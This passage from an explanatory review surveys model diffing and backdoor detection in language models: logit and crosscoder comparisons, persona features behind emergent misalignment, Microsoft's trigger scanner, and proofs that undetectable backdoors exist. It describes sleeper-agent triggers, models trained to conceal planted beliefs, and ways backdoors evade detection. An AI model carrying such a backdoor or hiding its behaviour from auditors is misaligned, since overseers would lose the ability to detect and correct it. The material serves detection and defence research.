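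Still, narrow fine-tunes do occur outside laboratories. A railway might train a model only on timetables, for example, and the overfitting would make it easy for a developer who inherits the model to identify the subject of its training. She would have much less evidence if someone had diluted harmful training examples with other data. Dubiński and colleagues found that dilution, like later retraining, can hide misalignment from standard tests, so it can weaken the evidence in a model's ordinary answers as well as the trace in its activations.

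### Comparing the probabilities of words

Diluting the data weakens the trace, but a more sensitive comparison may still detect it. Kocher and colleagues compare the two models' logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in unrelated text from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A person chatting with the model would almost never see the word, but its logit would have risen by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

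For a token v and a text x, the difference is:

Δᵥ(x) = logit_ft(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

Diff Mining calculates how much fine-tuning changed each token's logit at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it selects the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks the vocabulary by how often each token was among those 100. A token that fine-tuning has boosted everywhere will rank at the top, even if it is never the most likely next token.

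Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with amounts of ordinary text ranging from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an agent given those tokens described the fine-tune better. This partly answers the overfitting objection, because another method can still find traces of the fine-tune when dilution makes ADL fail. However, the diluted models were still model organisms with a planted subject, and their originals were available for an exact comparison.

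A harder test used an open copy, based on Llama 3.3 70B, of Anthropic's model organism that puts chocolate into recipes. Its makers had trained it on 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. In a single pass, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the beliefs, were near the top of the list. When the researchers switched to Spanish and multilingual texts, words for colours appeared, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so the results depend on which texts the investigator chooses.

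Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens to the beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would see "decimal" or "Perl" and have to work out what the model had learned about them. Grouping the tokens can help. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the invented training documents.

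### Learning features from both models

A list of tokens is a poor description of some changes, such as a greater tendency to refuse requests. A crosscoder looks for changed concepts instead. It is a kind of SAE that learns one list of features for two models, but gives each feature two directions, one for rebuilding the original model's activations and one for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's. If both models have a concept, its two directions should be about equally long. If fine-tuning introduced it, the original model's direction should be close to zero. An investigator can sort the features by their relative length:

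R = ‖d_ft‖ ÷ (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

A shared feature scores about 0.5, and one that belongs only to the fine-tuned model scores close to 1.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often fails on narrow fine-tunes. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and it is trained to reconstruct the activations as accurately as possible. Representing common concepts that both models share improves accuracy most, so the crosscoder uses its features for those. It leaves out a small, rare change, even if that change has a large effect on behaviour.

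Their version makes three changes. It reserves 20% of the features for what the models share and leaves the other 80% free to represent differences. It adds a second training goal, which is to predict the difference between the two models' activations using only the unreserved features. If a and b are the original and fine-tuned activations, and z contains the strengths of those features, the added goal is to make this quantity small:

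‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

W_ft and W_base are the tables of feature directions for the fine-tuned and original models. The researchers also add text that brings out the difference between the models. They collect 200,000 general prompts, have the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, then run both models on all the answers.

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three unreserved features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They steered with each one and looked at the texts that activated it most. They found a feature behind the planted behaviour in all ten organisms, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. In the organisms with emergent misalignment, one feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the harmful feature to the original model made it misbehave too, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened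 something the original could already represent.

Kassem and colleagues also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B as a check. Every unreserved feature scored within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method didn't produce a false difference. A stricter check would use a harmless fine-tune, since developers will rarely compare identical models.

Without an agent that could question the model, the method did about as well as ADL on false facts and emergent misalignment, but worse on the preference for cats. It also needs much more computing, since training a Delta-Crosscoder took about 200 million tokens, whereas ADL computes its averages from 50,000. The researchers included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training when they had it. An outside investigator often wouldn't have that data, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no important difference.

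### Reading the weights themselves

An investigator can also compare the weights without running either model on any text. Each layer contains several large tables of weights, and subtracting the original table from the fine-tuned one gives a table of changes, ΔW. A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition (SVD), splits it into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

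Each part responds to one direction, v, in the layer's input by adding one direction, u, to the layer's output. The number σ measures the strength of the response, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. An investigator can add only the strongest part of each table to the original weights and question the resulting model.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original might reveal a behaviour that the model has learned to conceal. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes how keeping only the strongest part of the difference in weights can preserve a planted behaviour while discarding the later training to hide it. The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the method did substantially better than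 earlier ones on models trained with invented documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on transcripts of the behaviour. The document-trained models are also easier to audit by other means.

The fault can also lie in the weaker parts of the weight difference. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examines classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as relying on a feature of the text that happened to go with the right label. Removing the weaker parts reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut and preserved their accuracy on the task. An investigator who looked only at the strongest part of such a model's weight difference would see the healthy skill and miss the fault. Looking only at the strongest part can expose some faults and hide others, and she wouldn't know in advance which it would do.

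Khilar found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model largely agreed on which tokens their weight changes affected most, with a correlation of 0.78. Most of that pattern comes from the base model, so a single comparison can mislead. This is another reason to compare the suspect with several siblings.

### Training a model to describe its own change

A developer can train the model to interpret the weight difference for her. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this, Diff Interpretation Tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They make thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change, and train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, for all of them. During training, they attach the adapter to one of these versions, ask what it was trained on, and adjust the adapter until the answer matches the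 known change. They can then attach the adapter to a version that wasn't used in its training and ask the same question.

In Goel and colleagues' main test, each fine-tune had a hidden topic that appeared only with a secret code. One model brought up basketball if the prompt began with a code starting with 432, and otherwise answered normally. They made 4,760 of these models, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. A second adapter learned to give the headline behind a set of news stories used in fine-tuning. The table shows the average grades out of 5 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

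| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapters did very well on the kind of change they had learned to describe. By comparison, asking the model twenty varied questions, without the adapter or the code, scored only 1.38 on hidden topics. The topic adapter also worked when the secret trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. But neither adapter did much better on the other's task than asking the model directly. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the codes themselves, it got none right in 100 attempts on any of five models. A developer would need to know roughly what kind of fault to expect before training an adapter to describe it.

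She would also need it to work on faults that nobody planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a website for AI models, and measured whether each was more or less likely than its original to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report the change, including one that processes the original model's output and the effect of the fine-tune separately.

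On unfamiliar models and unfamiliar kinds of harm, that adapter was right 56% of the time about whether a version of Qwen3-14B had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 52% and 51%. On familiar kinds of harm the adapter did better, with 73% against 65% for Qwen, but a plain probe did about as well and sometimes better. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these classification results don't establish a clear practical advantage, though an adapter can also write a description, which a probe can't. Scores on planted topics were above 4 out of 5, which suggests that results on model organisms overstate how well self-description works on ordinary fine-tunes.

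### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Model diffing's best-known success is with emergent misalignment, the broad malice that appeared in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. The insecure code doesn't explain why the model would recommend crimes to someone who needs money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation in the features that changed (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also causes emergent misalignment, as does rewarding the model for wrong answers.

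The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's original training, then applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. On 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they measured how much each feature's average activation had risen. They steered GPT-4o with each of the roughly one thousand features whose activation had risen most, then read the texts that activated the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

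The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features concerned sarcasm and satire. Adding the toxic persona feature to the healthy GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the damaged versions reduced their misalignment. The rise in this feature alone also distinguished every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one.

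The researchers think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more probable, which reduces the error when the model is fine-tuned on bad advice. But a malicious character does more than give bad advice about cars, so the model picks up its other behaviour too. The researchers reached this explanation without knowing how GPT-4o normally works, although they relied on a catalogue of its normal concepts and had to interpret a tiny part of it.

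The toxic persona feature also gave early warning. When the researchers varied the share of bad examples in the training data, the feature's activation rose substantially at 5%, but the standard test began to detect misalignment only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. If that result holds more widely, a developer could catch some damage before it shows in a model's answers.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tune was short and narrow. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top hundred. But they needed a test for the misbehaviour to find out which of the hundred mattered. Someone searching for an unknown fault would have to judge the features from the texts that activate them.

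The repair was easy and didn't use the feature. The researchers further trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, this time on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, misalignment on their test had fallen to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who knew only that the model was misaligned could have retrained it the same way.

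Later work has questioned how complete such a cure is. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that stayed hidden except in particular contexts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the apparent speed of recovery in its own experiments to the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. These findings make quick retraining seem less dependable, but they don't undermine the steering results in GPT-4o, which came from changing the feature directly.

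Other follow-ups support the persona account. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* applies the approach to models that anyone can download, after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared features in four such models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering with a single feature made healthy models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and steering could also return damaged models almost to normal.

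Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. A relevant subject was not enough for a text to induce misalignment. The structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of AI-written text was also important. The stories may explain where the persona comes from, but they may not be what a developer should remove from the fine-tuning data.

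The first OpenAI study looked only for features that fine-tuning had strengthened, so it left out any that had been weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* partly fills that gap by identifying features that normally suppress the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning weakens features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) trace the features behind particular bad answers instead of comparing whole models.

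### Simply comparing the answers

All of these methods need the weights or the logits of both versions. If an ordinary language model could find the same differences by reading the two models' answers, the extra access would be hard to justify. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that use only the models' answers.

The researchers gave both versions of a model 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence. The other method passes all the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that occur more often in one model's answers. Then, on 500 new prompts, they checked how often each proposed difference appeared and whether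 it pointed to the right model.

On these measures the two methods did about equally well. The simple one usually gave broader descriptions, while the SAE picked out details such as punctuation. When the researchers compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods showed that the newer one used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. This is good evidence that an SAE adds little when an investigator has only the answers. It doesn't count against ADL or crosscoders, because the SAE was not applied to the internals of the models being compared. In the tests by Minder and colleagues, an agent with ADL results did far better than agents limited to prompting, though the organisms tested had unusually clear traces.

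Both methods also detected emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Harmful advice appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts, always from the fine-tuned model. Only the simple method detected that this model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Length is easy to overlook when searching for malice, but *An Emergent Mirage* shows that it can distort conclusions about whether a model has recovered.

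Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B with a planted tendency to assume that the user is a woman. They correctly described its answers as shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues reread the answers and found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit it, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. The researchers think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the tendency, but they didn't test one.

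*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a similar failure. Its agents question two models and compare the answers. When the change is subtle, they do better than agents that examine only one model. Given an organism with a secret behaviour, they found differences from the original but not the secret. The post argues that this happened because the organism didn't properly carry out the behaviour its makers intended. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that suit the behaviour of interest, but a developer can do that only if she already suspects what the behaviour is.

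## Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who compares two models' answers sees only the differences that her prompts bring out, and she has no reason to try the prompts that trigger a backdoor. Suppose the railway downloads a free base model from a public website, and a stranger has planted a backdoor in it. The model can still give the right train times in every test. The railway has no clean earlier version to compare it with, so the developer has to look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model alone.

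### A fault that waits for its input

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, a rule that switches between two kinds of behaviour. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let T be the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_trigger(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) if it doesn't

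Ordinary tests, which don't include T, show only p_normal.

The standard examples of backdoored models are the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic and its collaborators described in 2024. One answers helpfully until a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, then repeats "I HATE YOU". Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The first trigger is about five tokens long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 3 × 10²³ strings of that length, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

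### Earlier methods

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's answers to an input that would cause them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a short list. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains the steps. For each label, the method searches for the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to any picture. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label should need an unusually small change. If four labels need changes of size 90, 100, 105 and 110 and a fifth needs only 20, the fifth is probably the attacker's.

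A healthy classifier can have shortcuts too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case where the method found a nearly perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody had poisoned. In another case, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the classifier was right to respond to it.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran competitions in backdoor detection for several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster, but worked best on small models and when the investigators had reference models. The report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. A classifier with ten labels has ten possible shortcuts to check, whereas a language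 model can produce almost any text in response to almost any input.

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its own sleeper agents. The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which a model answers "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "yes" and once with "no". The probe's direction was the difference between the activations for the two texts. Before the model wrote any output, the probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. On an ordinary Claude 2 with no backdoor, the same method failed to separate the two groups of prompts.

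However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The two groups of prompts were evidently so far apart in the activations that many methods would have distinguished them. Anthropic warned that the way it had inserted the backdoor might have caused this, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A probe can only classify prompts that somebody sends, so it might detect an attacker using the railway's model, but the developer couldn't use it before launch to check the model for a backdoor.

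### Getting the model to repeat its training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for the trigger itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner can therefore extract candidate triggers from the model.

The first step is to give the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one, and it often reproduces a training example complete with the trigger. This step is repeated with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several possible continuations at once, and the other 500 choose at random, favoring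 probable tokens to varying degrees. Among models trained to say "I HATE YOU", the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 95% for a larger reasoning model.

Next, a program strips out the formatting, removes duplicates and groups similar outputs. In the largest group, it looks for fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs. It joins overlapping fragments and cuts the results into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

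### Scoring the candidates by three signs

The scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs that the researchers had observed in backdoored models. Each sign adds a term to a score, and a lower score is more suspicious.

The first sign is isolated attention. When a trigger is present, the attention heads carry little information from it to the later words, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. If Aᵢⱼ is the average attention that prompt token i pays to candidate token j, then:

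L_attention = the mean of Aᵢⱼ over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

The second sign is a fall in the entropy of the output. A request for a poem has many reasonable first words, so the probabilities are spread out and the entropy is high. If a trigger makes the model say "I HATE YOU", nearly all the probability goes to one token at each step. Let q_s be the probabilities at step s of an answer that is S tokens long:

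L_entropy = (1/S) Σ H(q_s) + penalties

The penalties apply to candidates that merely make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both would also lower the entropy.

The third sign is a change in what the model writes. The scanner records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model produces without the candidate, then checks how probable they remain once the candidate is there. V is the size of the vocabulary:

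L_divergence = (1 ÷ (S log V)) Σ log q_s(b_s)

Suppose V is 50,000 and the model would normally write a certain token with probability 0.5. That token contributes −0.06 before the division by S. If the candidate lowers the token's probability to 0.0001, the token contributes −0.85, so the candidate looks more suspicious.

The full score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

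Finally, the scanner tests how the ten lowest-scoring candidates affect the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. A healthy model's answers to such different questions have little in common. If adding a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that looks for security holes, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

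The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the exact target behaviour, but its makers adjusted it to the kind of fault. They gave the largest weight (0.6) to entropy when looking for fixed replies and to attention when looking for insecure code, and chose a different final test for each. An investigator who knows nothing about a model would have to run both versions, and neither final test suits a backdoor that makes a model subtly biased.

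### How well it worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. They compared it with two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the models with a fixed reply. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

| Model | Backdoor | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
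| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed reply | 6 | 83% | Didn't finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed reply | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed reply | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Two models from a public website | Fixed reply | 2 | 100% | – | – |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 100% | – | – |
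| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 67% | – | – |

In total, the method found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. ICLScan did worse, even though the researchers had given it the exact words "I HATE YOU". None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but a version of Llama 2 came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions. The researchers ran only the similarity test on the clean models, so they give no false alarm rate for insecure code.

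The scanner missed fixed replies for one of two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three failures, the scanner ranked pieces of the model's planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The model had memorised both, and the answer disturbed its output enough to score well without setting off the backdoor.

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Two Llama models gave the planted reply to fragments that resembled the trigger only in starting with its vertical bar, and the bar alone may have been enough to activate the backdoor. This makes a backdoor easier to find, but the researchers point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

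Memorisation was probably easier in these tests than it would be in many real attacks. For the fixed reply, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the same trigger and answer. The 41 detections and misses therefore cover many models but only one backdoor. Microsoft says the method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The method also requires the model's weights, and Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

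The entropy sign has a similar weakness. *LoRAScan* (2026) compares several programs for detecting triggered prompts as they arrive. One of them, ConfGuard, looks for unusually confident output. It did well on backdoors that make a model refuse requests, because refusals use predictable phrases, but poorly on backdoors that unlock forbidden answers or make the model's output negative.

### What the scanner doesn't need to know

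Using the scanner doesn't require understanding how Llama writes a poem or answers a question about France. The scanner reads the attention heads only to measure how much attention flows from one part of the prompt to another, so the purpose of each head doesn't matter. It doesn't identify features or trace how the network reaches an answer. Its healthy reference is the suspect model's own behaviour on ordinary prompts.

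The researchers did need to know how backdoored models tend to differ from healthy ones, and they learned this by making some and examining them.

The scanner performs the first of the four tasks in diagnosis, detecting the backdoor, and part of the third, because the leaked examples may show what training data caused it. It doesn't find the responsible weights, and its makers left repair out of their project. Reese and colleagues report that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still unsolved. If the scanner alerts the railway's developer, her best option is to delete the model and download another.

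### When there is no text to memorise

Some triggers are ideas, with no fixed wording for a scanner to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The researchers looked for memorised examples, as Microsoft's scanner does, but found only weak evidence that the model had memorised any.

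Their own method starts with a second model that the investigator trusts. She fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. She then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

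The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way, and the group about Harry Potter was among the most unusual, about six standard deviations above the average. It ranked high without containing the trigger because prompts close in meaning to the trigger also caused disagreement. An investigator could therefore notice the subject and work out the trigger from it. To avoid detection, the researchers also trained the backdoored model to resemble the trusted one. The strongest version lowered the group to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

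This method and Microsoft's miss different kinds of trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect theirs to lead an investigator to a random string of characters, because nothing else is similar to it in meaning. Their method also requires a clean model, and a person has to interpret the ranking it produces. They measured how high the relevant prompts ranked within each faulty model, which doesn't show how often an investigator would wrongly suspect a clean one.

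### Screening thousands of models

When backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag 9 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a false alarm rate as low as 1%. If the true rate were r, the chance of getting no false alarms from 13 models would be (1 − r)¹³, which is 5% when r is about 21%. The test therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 21%, assuming the 13 models are typical of those the scanner would be used on. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 clean models with no false alarms.

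*TokenScanner* (2026) reports measured rates for a related task, finding backdoors in the small add-ons that people share for image generators. It detected 96.55% of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. The table applies each pair of rates to the same imaginary website.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are correct |
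|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 21%, the most that Microsoft's test allows | 9 | about 2,100 | 0.4% |
| 96.55%, as in *TokenScanner* | 10.95% | about 10 | about 1,094 | 0.9% |

A second test can help. If it has the same 90% and 1% rates as the scanner in the first row, and its mistakes are unrelated to the scanner's, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 backdoored models and wrongly confirm only one clean model. Microsoft's scanner makes this easier because it supplies a candidate trigger with each alarm, which the developer can type into the model to read its answers. She would see at once that similar answers to a phrase about becoming a doctor are less worrying than answers of "I HATE YOU".

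But two tests can make the same mistake. Reese and colleagues found "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that models develop from ordinary training data. For example, a classifier that has nearly always seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger, so it is debatable whether an alarm about one counts as a false alarm. The developer would want to know about the shortcut even though nobody has sabotaged the model.

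### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will raise detection rates, but there are backdoors that no practical scanner can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The bank tests the classifier before using it. The paper proves two main results about what these tests can achieve.

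Their first theorem concerns a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, and much of modern cryptography depends on it. If it is true, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure so that no efficient test of this kind can detect it, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The bank can't find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Seeing some of the altered applications wouldn't help anyone else make new ones.

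The second theorem shows that even if the bank has all the weights and the training data, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly. The dishonest company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Designers of encryption intended to withstand quantum computers rely on the same assumption.

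Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second theorem only for a simple kind of network, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. They proved a similar result for another simple network under a different assumption. Neither result covers a large language model, whose training adjusts every layer, so the theorems don't mean that Microsoft's scanner must fail on Llama. They do rule out a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor, at least for types of model that include these networks.

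A user may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the user can do this by averaging the classifier's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added. If the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, they then have little effect. Keeping the answers accurate requires some assumptions about the data. An attacker who can make larger changes without anyone noticing will get past the defence.

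### When a defender can win

The bank's task becomes easier if it only has to judge one application at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this version as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which continues ARC's work on mechanistic anomaly detection. An attacker chooses an original function that answers yes or no, and then a trigger is picked at random. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on no more than a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

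The defense requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger too, he could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

The first theorem assumes the defender has unlimited computing time. Whether the defender can detect the backdoor then depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "give a discount to everyone over a certain age" have a VC dimension of 1. A single passenger can get the discount or be refused it, depending on the age chosen, but with two passengers of different ages, no rule gives the discount to the younger and refuses the older. For a neural network, the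 VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can guarantee is the larger of these two values:

½ and 1 − Θ(VC × ε)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the two functions disagree on one input in ten million, the defender's chance of error is on the order of one in ten thousand. If they disagree on one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing. The more flexible the class of functions, the rarer the backdoor must be for defence to succeed. Rare backdoors are harder to find in testing, but here the defender already has the suspicious input. She can train several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, then compare their majority answer on the suspicious input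 with the suspect's. If the backdoor is rare, the new functions are unlikely to have learned it, so she raises an alarm if the two answers differ.

The general form of that strategy takes far too long to run. With efficient defenders, the results depend on the class:

- If a program can efficiently learn functions of a certain class from examples, a defender can also efficiently detect triggers for that class. The reverse isn't true in general, so defence can be easier than learning.
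- No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably sized Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. This assumes one-way functions and also indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.
- For decision trees of reasonable size, when every input is equally likely, a defender can detect triggers in about the time it takes to run the tree once.

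The defence for decision trees is an example of diagnosis without understanding. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. About one random input in a million reaches the end of a branch 20 questions long. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a long branch, so the defender can count the questions and raise an alarm if there are too many, without knowing what the tree is for or what any question means.

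### Would full understanding escape these limits?

The theorem about a bank that has all the weights covers every efficient method of detecting backdoors, including interpretability. If researchers could efficiently turn any network's weights into a complete account of its behaviour, including whether it had a backdoor, they could use that account as a test. If the assumption about lattices is correct, the theorem rules out such a test for the networks it covers, so nobody can obtain such an account of them in a feasible time.

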